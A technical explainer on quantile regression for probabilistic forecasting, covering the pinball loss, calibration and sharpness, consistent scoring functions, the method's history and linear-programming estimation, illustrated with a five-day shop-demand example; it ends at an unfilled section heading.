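# Quantile regression for probabilistic forecasting

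## What is a quantile forecast, and why would anyone want one?

Quantile regression estimates the value that an uncertain quantity has a chosen probability of staying at or below, given what the forecaster already knows. An electricity supplier might use it to estimate the level of demand that tomorrow evening has a 90% chance of not exceeding, whereas ordinary regression would estimate the average demand. *Regression Quantiles* (Koenker and Bassett, 1978) introduced the method for linear models. Forecasters now apply it to weather, energy, retail sales, economics and finance, often with neural networks or collections of decision trees instead of linear models.

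Most everyday forecasts are point forecasts, which give a single number, such as 48 units sold tomorrow. A probabilistic forecast gives a probability distribution over the possible outcomes (Gneiting and Katzfuß, 2014, *Probabilistic forecasting*). A whole distribution is awkward to publish, so many forecasters issue a few of its quantiles, a format that *Model Diagnostics and Forecast Evaluation for Quantiles* (Gneiting, Wolffram and colleagues, 2023) calls "ubiquitous".

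### Five days of demand

Suppose demand for a product at a shop was 20, 30, 40, 50 and 100 units on the past five days. For any number x, F(x) is the share of those days on which demand was at or below x. A quantile level, written τ (tau), is a probability between 0 and 1. The τ-quantile is the smallest x for which F(x) is at least τ. This is the definition in Koenker's textbook *Quantile Regression* (2005). A percentile is a quantile with its level multiplied by 100.

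| Demand x | F(x), share of days at or below x | Levels τ whose quantile is x |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.2 | up to 0.2 |
| 30 | 0.4 | above 0.2, up to 0.4 |
| 40 | 0.6 | above 0.4, up to 0.6 |
| 50 | 0.8 | above 0.6, up to 0.8 |
| 100 | 1.0 | above 0.8 |

So the 0.75-quantile is 50. (Software does not always agree on samples this small. Excel's PERCENTILE.INC function returns 50 for these data and PERCENTILE.EXC returns 75, because the second function interpolates halfway between 50 and 100. With thousands of observations the difference usually becomes negligible.)

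The mean of the five days is 240/5 = 48, and it is the right number for estimating totals. If the next 30 days resemble the past five, the shop should expect to need about 30 × 48 = 1,440 units. The median, or 0.5-quantile, is 40, with two days on either side, and a buyer who multiplied that by 30 would order 1,200 units and probably run short. The mean is less good as a description of one day, because the single day at 100 raises it a lot and demand was below it on three days out of five. The median suits someone who wants to know what a typical day looks like, or who wants a forecast that is as likely to be too high as too low.

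The choice between the mean and the median depends on how errors are measured. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2011) lists squared error and absolute error among the common measures. Over the five days, the mean, 48, has the smaller total squared error (3,880, against 4,200 for the median), and the median, 40, has the smaller total absolute error (100, against 108 for the mean).

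The 0.75-quantile, 50, suits someone who wants to run short on at most one day in four. A forecaster might aim above the median because errors in the two directions often cost different amounts. In Koenker's example, underestimating by a unit costs three times as much as overestimating by one, so the best single number to report is the 75th percentile. A shop that loses more from an empty shelf than from a leftover unit is in roughly that position.

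Quantiles and the mean also respond differently to extreme values. Suppose demand on the busiest day had been 200 units instead of 100. The mean would rise from 48 to 68, while the median would stay at 40 and the 0.75-quantile at 50. Koenker (2017), in *Quantile regression 40 years on*, describes quantiles as local because probability can move around above the median without changing it, as long as none crosses to the other side. This is a clear advantage if the 200 was a typing error. If it was real, a forecast of only the median and the 0.75-quantile omits information the shop needed, because only quantiles at levels above 0.8 would have changed.

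### Quantiles that depend on covariates

The five numbers so far are interchangeable because nothing distinguishes one day from another. In practice, the forecaster has information relevant to tomorrow, such as the price, the weekday or last month's sales. A variable that the forecaster knows in advance and uses is called a covariate. The conditional distribution is the distribution of the outcome given particular values of the covariates, and a conditional quantile is a quantile of that distribution. If the 100 came on a Saturday, the 0.75-quantile for Saturdays may be far above 50, and the 0.75-quantile for Tuesdays may be below 50.

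Growth charts are probably the most familiar example of conditional quantiles. The outcome is a child's height, the covariate is age, and the 0.97 curve gives, at each age, the height that 97% of children do not exceed. Koenker and three co-authors estimated such curves from 2,305 Finnish children, each measured about 20 times on average between birth and the age of 20. With so many children, a statistician could almost find the quantile for ten-year-olds by sorting them by height. But if the covariates also include parents' height and last year's height, each group shrinks to a child or two. The shop has the same problem, because it may never have had a rainy Saturday at exactly this price. Instead of sorting, quantile regression minimises an error measure, the pinball loss, which can be used with any model that has adjustable coefficients.

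Two forecast quantiles make a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the outcome with a probability equal to the difference between the two quantile levels. The 0.25- and 0.75-quantiles of the shop's data are 30 and 50, so "30 to 50" is a 50% interval. It contains three of the five days, or 60%, because both endpoints count and the share can change only in steps of a fifth. The 0.1- and 0.9-quantiles give an 80% interval of 20 to 100. Both are central intervals, which leave the same probability outside at each end. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026), a comparison of weather forecasting methods, also uses central intervals. The endpoints of a central interval can be at different distances from the median. In the 80% interval, 20 is 20 units below the shop's median and 100 is 60 units above it.

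### Where a mean and a standard deviation mislead

The usual way to get an interval without quantiles is to forecast a mean and a standard deviation (a measure of the typical distance from the mean) and assume a bell-shaped normal distribution. The shop's standard deviation is about 31 units, so the 95% interval, the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, runs from −13 to 109. Demand cannot be negative, yet this normal distribution puts about 6% of its probability below zero. It also puts the 0.75-quantile at 69 instead of 50, and the median at 48, the same as the mean, because the distribution is symmetric. These errors arise because the shop's demand is skewed. One large value inflates the standard deviation, which widens the interval equally on both sides.

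A changing spread causes a different problem, even when no outcome is skewed. Suppose a larger shop has equal numbers of quiet and busy days. Demand is normally distributed with a mean of 200 on both, but the standard deviation is 10 on quiet days and 50 on busy ones. A forecaster who ignores the type of day finds an overall standard deviation of about 36 and issues the standard 80% interval, 200 plus or minus 46. That interval contains demand on practically every quiet day but on only 64% of busy days. Over all days the coverage is about 82%, so checking the overall record would not reveal the problem.

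Koenker finds something similar in real data, modeling the monthly interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills from 1971 to 2015 as a function of the previous month's rate and recent changes. Least squares, the standard method for estimating a conditional mean, gives the previous rate a coefficient of 0.99, which suggests that the rate wanders from its previous level. In the quantile estimates, the coefficient is broadly below 1 for quantiles under the median and above 1 for those over it. The high and low quantiles therefore move apart as the rate rises, so a forecast with one fixed standard deviation would understate the uncertainty when rates are high and overstate it when they are low.

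The mean can still be useful. When the noise is normal, least squares has well-known optimality properties. A forecaster can also let the standard deviation vary with the covariates, which fixes the quiet-and-busy problem but not the skewness. Another option is to transform the data towards normality, as the established method for growth charts did, using three quantities that vary by age. In the comparison on the Finnish children, that method smoothed away too much detail at its default settings. With looser settings it matched the quantile curves closely, but its underlying parameters then varied erratically with age. The comparison comes from a developer of quantile regression and covers one data set, so it is better evidence that the quantile approach is convenient than that the alternative fails.

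### Coverage, calibration and sharpness

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall at or below a forecast quantile, or inside a prediction interval. If a shop forecasts the 0.9 quantile of demand on each of 200 days and demand is at or below the forecast on 170 of them, the coverage is 85%.

A forecasting method is calibrated if events to which it gives probability p occur with relative frequency p (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2004, *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*). The shop's forecast falls short of that standard, since its observed frequency of 85% is further below the stated 90% than chance would usually produce in 200 independent days.

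Sharpness is how narrow the forecast distribution is, and a common measure of it is the average width of the prediction intervals. It depends only on the forecast, so forecasters can compute it before observing any outcomes, whereas checking calibration requires the outcomes as well.

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, proposed the rule most of the field now follows, to maximise sharpness subject to calibration. Calibration comes first because sharpness alone is easy to achieve. As *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (2024) points out, a forecast with all its probability on one number is as sharp as possible and probably badly calibrated. *Training-Free Probabilistic Time-Series Forecasting with Conformal Seasonal Pools* (2026) considers nominal 95% intervals that contain the outcome only about 66%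 of the time. Such intervals would leave an electricity system short of reserve capacity and cause a medical screening programme to misclassify high-risk patients, and the paper argues that a competitive quantile loss does not excuse them.

Calibration alone is not enough either, because a calibrated interval can be wider than necessary. In the quiet-and-busy shop, the single interval was 92 units wide every day. A forecaster who uses the type of day as a covariate issues an interval about 26 units wide on quiet days and 128 on busy ones, for an average of 77. These intervals contain 80% of outcomes on each kind of day. Good covariates can make intervals both better calibrated and narrower, which is the main reason to estimate conditional quantiles instead of taking quantiles from the whole historical record.

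### Before 1978

The idea of fitting a line by its absolute errors is older than least squares, which dates from 1805. In the 1750s the Jesuit mathematician Rogerius Boscovich had five measurements of the length of one degree of latitude, from Quito to Lapland, and wanted a single figure for how far the earth flattens towards the poles. Any two measurements determine a line, so he had ten candidate slopes, and in 1755, as Farebrother recounts in *Boscovich, Rogerius Josephus*, he had no firm idea of what to do with them beyond averaging. Two years later he had a principle: choose the line whose errors sum to zero and whose absolute errors have the smallest total. He published a geometrical procedure for finding it in 1760, in his notes to a Latin poem, and Pierre-Simon Laplace later put the procedure into algebra. The slope of this line is a weighted median, but the condition that errors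 sum to zero ties the intercept to the means of the data, and Koenker and Bassett (1985), in *On Boscovich's Estimator*, confirmed Francis Edgeworth's description of the method as a "remarkable hybrid". Edgeworth himself dropped the condition in 1888, so that both slope and intercept minimised the absolute errors. His method was awkward to compute by hand, and it languished until the 1950s, when researchers recognised it as a linear program, meaning the minimisation of a linear cost under linear constraints, for which general algorithms had just become available. (Boscovich had come close to one of them. Richard Cottle has shown, according to INFORMS's *Optimization/Mathematical Programming*, a history page by the operations research society, that the 1757 method is a variant of the simplex algorithm for such problems.)

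All of this work concerned the median. As far as Koenker knows, nobody had been interested in regression models for other quantiles before he and Bassett took up the question in the mid-1970s. Their 1978 paper extended the idea to every quantile level by weighting errors above and below the line unequally. Edgeworth's method is the special case of equal weights. A forecaster can then fit a separate line for each level to the same data. *Quantile Regression* (Koenker and Hallock, 2001) illustrates the approach with chief executives' pay, household spending on food and infant birthweight.

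## Why does minimising the pinball loss yield a quantile?

Forecasters now call Koenker and Bassett's unequal weighting of errors the pinball loss, or the check, tick or quantile loss. For a quantile level τ, a forecast q and an outcome y, the loss is

- τ(y − q) if y is at or above q,
- (1 − τ)(q − y) if y is below q.

Plotted against y, the pinball loss is a V with its point at the forecast and one arm steeper than the other unless τ = 0.5. At τ = 0.75, each unit of demand above the forecast adds 0.75 to the loss and each unit below it adds 0.25, the same three-to-one ratio as in Koenker's example. At τ = 0.5 the loss is half the absolute error, so minimising it gives the median, as Edgeworth's method did. The formula contains only weights and distances, so it is not obvious why, at τ = 0.75, the forecast with the lowest average loss should also be one that 75% of outcomes do not exceed.

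### Counting days on each side

The shop's demand over five days was 20, 30, 40, 50 and 100 units. The table gives the pinball loss at τ = 0.75 for four candidate forecasts, including the mean, 48.

| Forecast | Loss when demand is 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 100 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 7.5 | 45 | 60 |
| 48 | 7 | 4.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 39 | 54 |
| 50 | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
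| 100 | 20 | 17.5 | 15 | 12.5 | 0 | 65 |

The 0.75-quantile, 50, has the lowest sum of the four. No other number gives a lower sum, which we can see by raising the forecast from 40. Each one-unit increase adds 0.25 to the loss on each of the three days when demand was at or below 40, and subtracts 0.75 on each of the two days when it was above 40. The sum therefore falls by 0.75 per unit, from 60 to 52.5, until the forecast reaches 50. Beyond 50, demand is below the forecast on four days and above it on one, so each further unit adds 1 and subtracts 0.75. The sum then rises by 0.25 per unit and reaches 65 at 100.

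The calculation depends only on the number of days on each side, which is also what defines a quantile. Raising the busiest day's value from 100 to 200 therefore left the 0.75-quantile at 50.

### The derivative of the expected loss

The same argument works for any distribution. Let F(q) be the probability that the outcome is at or below q, and raise the forecast by a tiny amount. With probability F(q) the outcome is already at or below the forecast, and the loss grows at the rate 1 − τ. With probability 1 − F(q) the outcome is above it, and the loss shrinks at the rate τ. The derivative of the expected loss is therefore

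(1 − τ)F(q) − τ(1 − F(q)) = F(q) − τ.

Koenker gets the same result by writing the expected loss as two integrals and differentiating. The derivative is negative while F(q) is below τ and positive once F(q) is above it, so the loss is lowest where F(q) = τ. Because F never decreases, neither does the derivative, so the expected loss is convex. A downhill search therefore cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not global.

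Sometimes F never equals τ. In the shop's data, F jumps from 0.6 to 0.8 at 50, skipping 0.75. The derivative changes sign at the jump, so the minimum is at the smallest x for which F(x) is at least τ.

The derivative also shows that if two forecasts are on the same side of the quantile, the nearer one never has the higher expected loss. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015) call this property order sensitivity in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*. It does not extend to forecasts on opposite sides. At τ = 0.75, a forecast of 80, which is 30 units too high, has the same summed loss of 60 as a forecast of 40, which is 10 units too low.

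### When several forecasts tie

At τ = 0.8, F equals τ from 50 up to 100, so the derivative is zero there and every forecast from 50 to 100 has a summed loss of 52. Steinwart and Christmann (2011), in *Estimating conditional quantiles with the help of the pinball loss*, prove that in general the minimisers of the expected loss are exactly the τ-quantiles, which form a closed interval that is usually a single point. *Constructing elicitable risk measures* (2025) calls the two ends of this interval the left and right quantiles. The "smallest x" definition picks the left one.

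The choice doesn't affect coverage, which is 80% whether the shop forecasts 50 or 99, because no outcome falls strictly between the two ends. It does matter to a manager who orders the forecast number of units. If F is strictly increasing, there are no ties. In samples, ties occur whenever τ times the number of observations is a whole number, but with thousands of days the two ends are usually close together.

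### From one distribution to a function of covariates

With covariates, the forecast is a function that returns a number for each set of covariate values, and the aim is to minimise its expected loss over all days. This expected loss is an average of conditional expected losses, one for each set of covariate values. The derivative argument applies to each of them, with the conditional distribution in place of F, so the conditional quantile minimises each one. The function that returns the conditional quantile therefore also minimises the average. Steinwart and Christmann add that, when the conditional quantiles are unique, any other minimiser differs from this function only in cases that have zero probability.

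The larger shop has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 10 on quiet days and 50 on busy ones. At τ = 0.9, a forecaster who doesn't know the type of day does best by always forecasting about 242, with an expected loss of 7.0 units a day. A forecaster who knows this covariate issues about 213 on quiet days and 264 on busy ones, and the expected loss falls to 5.3. This is an instance of a theorem by Holzmann and Eulert (2014), which Ehm and colleagues describe: if two forecasters each make ideal use of what they know, and one knows everything the other knows and more, the better-informed one has an expected score at least as good.

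This argument concerns expected loss, but a forecaster has only a sample. If each combination of covariate values occurs only once in the sample, a sufficiently flexible function can pass through every past outcome. Its loss on the sample would be zero at every τ, and it would not estimate any quantile. Practical methods therefore limit the functions they consider or add a penalty for complexity. Steinwart and Christmann analyse a method with such a penalty, a support vector machine trained with the pinball loss.

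### Two meanings of "consistent"

A scoring function turns a forecast and an outcome into a penalty, and the pinball loss is one example. A scoring function S is consistent for a feature of a distribution, such as the mean or a quantile, if

E[S(t, Y)] ≤ E[S(x, Y)]

for every distribution in the class considered, where Y is the outcome, t is the true value of the feature and x is any other forecast. In other words, nobody can lower their expected penalty by reporting something else. The score is strictly consistent if only true values of the feature reach the minimum. A score that is always zero is consistent for everything, which is why the strict version is the useful one. The pinball loss is strictly consistent for the τ-quantile among distributions with a finite mean. If the mean is infinite, so is the expected loss of every forecast, and there is nothing to compare.

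A poor forecaster can score better than a good one when the score doesn't match the quantity being forecast. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset value. The "statistician" knew how the data arose and forecast the true conditional mean each day, while the "pessimist" forecast 0.05 every day. The pessimist had the lower mean absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, because absolute error is consistent for the median and the statistician reported the mean. On squared error, which is consistent for the mean, the statistician scored 5.07 and the pessimist 7.61. Another forecaster, who knew as much as the statistician but reported the median, had a mean absolute error of 0.86.

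In statistics, "consistent" more often describes an estimator, a procedure for computing something from data. An estimator is consistent if its result converges to the true value as the sample grows. Consistency of a score is a property of a formula and involves no data. Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2025) warn in *Variable transformations in consistent loss functions* that the word has a different definition in each setting.

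The two properties are still connected. Dimitriadis, Fissler and Ziegel (2022), in *Characterizing M-estimators*, study estimators that minimise a model's average loss over a sample, assuming that some setting of the model's parameters gives the true feature at every covariate value. If the loss is strictly consistent for that feature, the true parameters uniquely minimise the expected loss. This is the core requirement for the estimates to converge to the true parameters, and the remaining conditions are mostly technical. (Koenker and Bassett (1978) worked out the large-sample behaviour of linear quantile regression.) The theorem also includes a less familiar converse, that an estimator of this kind can converge to the true parameters across a broad range of distributions only if its loss is consistent for the target.

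The breadth matters. For symmetric distributions the mean equals the median, and squared error then estimates the median perfectly well.

### Features that no score can target

A feature is elicitable if some scoring function is strictly consistent for it. Lambert, Pennock and Shoham coined the term in 2008 for an idea in earlier work by Osband. Means and quantiles are elicitable, but many other features are not, and a simple test rules out some of them. If the same forecast is best under each of two distributions, it must also be best under any mixture of them, because the expected score under the mixture is the weighted average of the two expected scores. This argument uses only the fact that expected loss is linear in the distribution, as *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (2026) points out.

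No score can be strictly consistent for the variance on its own, because mixing two distributions with the same variance can produce a different variance. Demand that is certain to be 20 has zero variance, and so does demand that is certain to be 100, but if the two values are equally likely, the variance is 1,600. Mixing does preserve a shared quantile, so if 50 is the 0.75-quantile of demand on Tuesdays and also on Saturdays, it is the 0.75-quantile of the two days pooled.

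Gneiting notes that the sum of two different quantiles is generally not elicitable either. The midpoint of an 80% prediction interval is half such a sum, so it generally can't be scored directly, although its two endpoints are easy to score separately. Expected shortfall, the average outcome beyond a chosen quantile and a popular measure of financial risk, is also not elicitable on its own.

### Which scores are consistent for a quantile?

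The pinball loss is not the only score that works. Take any function g that never decreases, apply it to both the forecast and the outcome, and compute the pinball loss of the results:

S(x, y) = τ(g(y) − g(x)) if y is at or above x, and (1 − τ)(g(x) − g(y)) if y is below x.

Gneiting calls these scores generalised piecewise linear. Choosing g(x) = x gives the pinball loss, and choosing the logarithm gives a score based on ratios instead of differences. All of them are consistent for the τ-quantile, because an order-preserving g does not change which outcomes are above the forecast. If g is strictly increasing, they are strictly consistent wherever the expected value of g(Y) is finite, so a bounded g also works when Y has an infinite mean.

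More surprisingly, the converse also holds, so under mild conditions no other scores have this property. The score must be non-negative and zero for a perfect forecast, it must vary continuously with the forecast, and its slope must do the same except where forecast and outcome are equal. Gneiting credits this result to Thomson (1979) and Saerens (2000), and his *Quantiles as optimal point forecasts* (2011) also reviews related work by Komunjer.

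Osband's method gives a short proof. Let the outcome be a with probability τ and b with probability 1 − τ, where a is less than b. Every number between a and b is then a τ-quantile, so a consistent score must have the same expected value at all of them. Its expected slope at any x between a and b is therefore zero:

τ × (slope at x when the outcome is a) + (1 − τ) × (slope at x when the outcome is b) = 0.

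Dividing through by τ(1 − τ) and rearranging shows that the slope for outcome a divided by 1 − τ equals minus the slope for outcome b divided by τ. The left side does not involve b and the right side does not involve a, so both must equal some quantity h(x) that depends only on the forecast. The slope of the score is then (1 − τ)h(x) when the outcome is below the forecast and −τh(x) when it is above. These are the slopes of the pinball loss multiplied by h(x). Integrating these slopes from the outcome to the forecast gives the generalised piecewise linear form, with h as the derivative of g. Because the score is never negative, g cannot decrease.

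On the shop's five days, the logarithmic score at τ = 0.75 sums to 1.10 for a forecast of 40, 0.96 for 48, 0.93 for 50 and 1.11 for 100, so 50 again has the lowest total. The two scores can still rank two non-optimal forecasts differently. The pinball loss is lower for 40 than for 85 (60 against 61.25), but the logarithmic score is lower for 85 (1.07 against 1.10).

Ehm and colleagues use a bet to explain the disagreement. Suppose a bettor can stake 1 unit of money and receive 4 back if demand exceeds some threshold. The bet is worth taking if the probability of exceeding the threshold is more than one in four, which means that the 0.75-quantile lies above the threshold. A bettor who relies on a forecast of that quantile will sometimes take a losing bet or decline a winning one, and each mistake costs money compared with perfect foresight. Every consistent score for a quantile is a weighted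 sum of these costs over all thresholds. The pinball loss weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic score puts more weight on low ones, so errors between 40 and 50 count for more per unit than errors between 50 and 85.

The mean minimises the expected squared error, whose derivative is 2(q − mean). Setting this derivative to zero balances the distances to outcomes above and below q, whereas minimising the pinball loss balances their probabilities. Savage showed in 1971 that, under similar conditions, the consistent scores for the mean are exactly the Bregman functions, φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x) for a convex function φ. Squared error is the case φ(x) = x². Weighting squared errors unequally produces an expectile, which Newey and Powell introduced in 1987, rather than a quantile. With weights of 0.75 above and 0.25 below, the expectile of the shop's data is about 63, while the quantile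 is 50.

### How close is a nearly minimal loss to the right quantile?

No fitted model reaches the exact minimum, so it matters how wrong a forecast can be when its loss is only slightly too high. For squared error, Tyralis and Papacharalampous show that the expected loss of a forecast z exceeds the minimum by exactly (z − mean)², whatever the distribution.

How much a forecast error raises the expected pinball loss depends on the distribution. Because the derivative of the expected loss is F(q) − τ, the excess loss (the amount by which expected loss is above its minimum) is the area between the curve F and the level τ, from the true quantile to the forecast. If F rises steeply at the quantile, that area grows quickly as the forecast moves away. If F is nearly flat there, a forecast can be far off with almost no excess loss. The shop at τ = 0.8 is the extreme case, where a forecast can be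 off by 50 units with no excess loss.

The penalty for missing the quantile is mild even in an ordinary case. Suppose demand is uniform between 0 and 100. The median is 50, and forecasting it gives an expected pinball loss of 12.5 at τ = 0.5. A forecast of 60 is 20% too high, but its expected loss is 13, only 4% more. A forecaster who does not know that the minimum is 12.5 could easily miss the error.

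Steinwart and Christmann turn this into a guarantee. In its simplest form their inequality is

√E[(f(X) − f\*(X))²] ≤ c × √(excess loss of f),

where X stands for the covariates, f is the fitted function, f\* is the true conditional quantile function and c is a constant. The left side is the typical size of the error in the quantile, as a root mean square. The key assumption is that enough probability lies near the quantile. For every set of covariate values there must be at least b × s of probability within a distance s on each side of the quantile, for all s up to some width a. They also assume bounded outcomes, which they rescale to lie between −1 and 1. On that scale c is 2/√(ab), so the guarantee weakens as the probability near the quantile thins out. For the median of a uniform outcome, c is about 2.8, while the exact relation for errors up to 1 has a factor of 2, so the bound is reasonably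 tight in that case.

Because of the square root, halving the bound on the error requires cutting the excess loss to a quarter. The assumption is also hardest to justify at extreme levels such as 0.99, where outcomes are sparse, so a low average pinball loss there is weaker evidence that the forecast is near the true quantile.

Later work has kept the condition while relaxing other assumptions. *Deep Distributional Learning with Non-crossing Quantile Network* (2025) uses a similar condition to bound the errors of neural networks, and *Conformalized Quantile Regression and Minimax Limits of Fixed-Score Calibration* (Isaev, Conrad and colleagues, 2026) allows unbounded outcomes. According to *Colorful Pinball* (Chen and Li, 2025), standard arguments typically give an error that shrinks like n^(−1/4) for a sample of size n without the condition, and like n^(−1/2) with it. With the condition,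 halving the error therefore takes four times as much data instead of sixteen.

A forecast can be close to the true quantile and still have the wrong coverage. Bounding the coverage error requires the opposite condition, that the probability density is not too high anywhere. Chen and Li prove that the gap between a forecast's coverage and τ is at most √(2M × excess loss), where M is the maximum of the density. Coverage can be far off when too much probability is concentrated in one place. If a 500-seat concert hall sells out on 40% of nights, the 0.9-quantile of attendance is 500. A forecast of 499.5 is half a seat too low and has an excess loss of only 0.15, but attendance is at or below 499.5 on just 60% of nights, not 90%.

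The same problem occurs on a smaller scale whenever the spread varies. In the shop with quiet and busy days, a forecast of the 0.9-quantile that is 10 units too high has an excess loss of about 0.57 and coverage of about 99% on quiet days, compared with 0.16 and 93% on busy days. The squared coverage error is roughly eight times as large on quiet days, but the excess loss is only three and a half times as large. Chen and Li conclude that the plain pinball loss gives too little weight to cases where the distribution is concentrated, and they multiply it by an estimate of the density at the quantile. They applied this to the errors of existing point forecasts on eight data sets, limiting the weights to keep training stable. Average squared coverage error was lower than with the unweighted loss on all eight, although on some of them the difference was smaller than the spread of the results.

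## How does linear quantile regression estimate conditional quantiles?

The estimator that Bassett and Koenker introduced in 1978 rests on a linear specification, the assumption that each conditional quantile is a weighted sum of the covariates. With k covariates, the τ-quantile of the outcome is

β₀(τ) + β₁(τ)x₁ + … + β_k(τ)x_k.

The coefficients β can differ between quantile levels. The forecaster estimates them by minimizing the total pinball loss over past observations. The model only has to be linear in the coefficients, so a covariate can be the square of the temperature or the logarithm of the price.

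If the only covariate is an indicator, such as whether a day is busy, the estimation problem splits into one for busy days and one for other days. The fitted value for each group is its sample quantile.

### Five days with a discount

Suppose the shop had offered a different discount on each of its five days.

| Discount (euros) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demand (units) | 30 | 20 | 100 | 40 | 50 |

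We can find the line for τ = 0.75 by starting with a line through the no-discount day, at 30 units, and making it steeper. Each extra unit of slope lifts the line by 1 unit at a discount of one euro, by 2 units at two euros, and so on. When the slope is between 3⅓ and 4, demand is below the line on the one-euro and three-euro days and above it on the two-euro and five-euro days. The total loss therefore changes by 0.25 × (1 + 3) − 0.75 × (2 + 5) = −4.25 per unit of slope. Above a slope of 4, demand on the five-euro day is also below the line, and the loss changes by 0.25 × (1 + 3 + 5) − 0.75 × 2 = +0.75 per unit of slope. The best line through the no-discount day is therefore 30 + 4 × discount.

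That line also passes through the five-euro day, so the remaining check is to tilt it about that point. Making it steeper adds 4.5 to the loss per unit of slope, and making it shallower adds 0.5. Because the total loss is convex and neither tilt lowers it, this line is the best overall, with a loss of 50.5. The next best of the ten lines through two of the five points has a loss of 53.3. For a discount of four euros, the forecast of the 0.75-quantile is 46 units.

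### The linear program, and why the line passes through data points

A residual is the outcome minus the fitted value. The linear program splits each residual into a positive part u and a negative part v, neither of which can be below zero. On the two-euro day u is 62 and v is 0, and on the one-euro day u is 0 and v is 14. The program is then to choose the coefficients, the u's and the v's to

minimise τ × (sum of the u's) + (1 − τ) × (sum of the v's),

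subject to fitted value + u − v = outcome for every observation.

At the minimum, at least one of u and v is zero for each day. If both were positive, subtracting the smaller from both would still satisfy the constraints and would lower the objective. The objective at the minimum therefore equals the total pinball loss.

For a model with two coefficients, the total loss is a surface above a plane whose axes are the intercept and the slope. Its flat faces meet at creases, where the fitted line touches a data point. Starting on any face, we can move downhill, or sideways if the face is level, until the line touches a point. We can then keep the line on that point and move along the crease in the same way until the line touches a second one. With p coefficients there are p such steps, so there is always a best fit that passes through at least p observations. Usually the number is exactly p,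 but Koenker's *Quantile Regression in R* mentions a data set in which 8 of the 21 observations lie exactly on one fitted plane with four coefficients.

The best-fitting line changes only at certain quantile levels. In his textbook, Koenker uses Boscovich's five measurements of the earth and finds that only four of the ten lines through pairs of these points are ever optimal. The line through Quito and Rome is best at every level below 0.21, and the line through Quito and Paris is best from there to 0.48. The line through Quito and Lapland is best at the median, and the line through Lapland and the Cape of Good Hope is best at the highest levels.

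Two fits can also tie for the lowest loss, just as any number between 50 and 100 was a 0.8-quantile of the shop's demand. *The Quantreg FAQ* argues that this is harmless because, with n observations, the gap between tied solutions shrinks like 1/n, while the uncertainty of the estimates shrinks only like 1/√n.

### How many observations lie below the fit?

A fitted line with an intercept, like a sample quantile, has about a share τ of the observations below it. Let N be the number of observations strictly below the fitted line and Z the number exactly on it. Raising the whole line by a tiny amount adds 1 − τ to the loss for each of the N + Z observations on or below it and subtracts τ for each of the others, which comes to N + Z − τn. Lowering the line changes the loss by τn − N. Neither change can be negative at the minimum, so N ≤ τn ≤ N + Z. In the usual case Z equals p, and

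N/n ≤ τ ≤ (N + p)/n.

For the shop, N is 2, and 0.75 is between 2/5 and 4/5. With 235 observations and two coefficients, a fit at τ = 0.9 must have 210 or 211 observations strictly below it.

The argument shifts the whole line up or down, which is possible only if the model has an intercept. Koenker (2017) explained this to a user on a software mailing list in *Help with a specific quantile regression problem*. Without an intercept, the best line for the shop at τ = 0.75 is 20 × discount, and demand is above it on two of the five days, more than the one in four that the bound allows. If the model includes an indicator for Saturdays, the forecaster can shift the Saturday line on its own, so the bounds also apply to Saturdays separately.

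The bounds are loose when there are many coefficients. With 200 observations and 50 coefficients, N at τ = 0.9 can be anywhere from 130 to 180. The bounds also apply only to the data used for fitting. When there are few observations per coefficient, the fraction of new outcomes that fall below a high fitted quantile tends to be less than τ.

### Transformations and outliers

If h is a function that never decreases, the τ-quantile of h(Y) is h applied to the τ-quantile of Y. This is called equivariance under monotone transformations. A forecaster can therefore estimate the 0.9-quantile of the logarithm of demand and take its exponential to forecast the 0.9-quantile of demand. The mean does not have this property. For the shop's five demands, the exponential of the average logarithm is 41 units, while the mean is 48.

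Equivariance is also useful when the data have a limit. A shop cannot sell more than it has in stock, so the 0.75-quantile of sales is the 0.75-quantile of demand or the stock, whichever is smaller. James Powell's 1986 estimator uses this idea for outcomes that cannot go below zero, replacing negative fitted values with zero. This makes the loss non-convex, so the fit is harder to compute.

This property holds for true quantiles, but generally not for linear fits. Fitting a straight line to the logarithm of demand and then exponentiating it gives a curve for demand, whereas fitting demand directly gives a straight line.

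A fitted quantile line resists outliers in the outcome just as a sample quantile does. If demand on the two-euro day had been 200 units instead of 100, the 0.75 line would still have been 30 + 4 × discount, but the least-squares line would have changed from 38.8 + 4.2 × discount to 61.8 + 2.8 × discount.

Errors in a covariate, by contrast, can change the fitted line substantially. If somebody had typed the five-euro discount as 50 euros, the best 0.75 line would have been about 39.4 + 0.2 × discount, and nearly all of the estimated effect of the discount would have disappeared. A point with an extreme covariate value can pull the line towards itself even if it isn't far above or below the line.

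The lecture slides *Semi and Nonparametric Econometrics (2019)* analyze the case where a small share of the recorded outcomes are wrong and far too high. The bias of least squares grows with the size of the errors. Quantile regression at level τ instead estimates the quantile of the correct outcomes at a slightly higher level, τ divided by the share of correct records, however large the errors are. If 2% of the records are wrong, a median forecast is actually the 0.51-quantile, and a 0.9-quantile forecast is roughly the 0.92-quantile. This no longer holds at τ = 0.99, because the wrong records are the top 2% of the data and the estimate falls among them. Inventory planners and risk managers often want quantiles this high.

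### Simplex and interior-point methods

The hand calculation for the shop was a small version of the simplex method, which moves from one corner of the loss surface to a better neighbouring corner until no neighbour is better. Koenker's R package, quantreg, uses a version of this method by default, and he recommends it in the documentation for problems well below 5,000 observations and 20 coefficients.

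On larger problems, moving from corner to corner becomes slow because there are so many corners along the way. Interior-point methods instead move through the inside of the region that the constraints allow, taking far fewer steps that each need more computation. For very large samples, the package can also predict which observations are clearly above or clearly below the line and merge each group into a single artificial observation. This works because those points affect the fit only through which side of the line they are on, and the program checks afterwards that it predicted the sides correctly.

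In his survey, Koenker reports that interior-point methods can handle models with several thousand coefficients if most entries in the covariate table are zero. He adds that, for still larger problems, attention has shifted to gradient descent, which improves the coefficients in small steps.

### How precise are the estimates?

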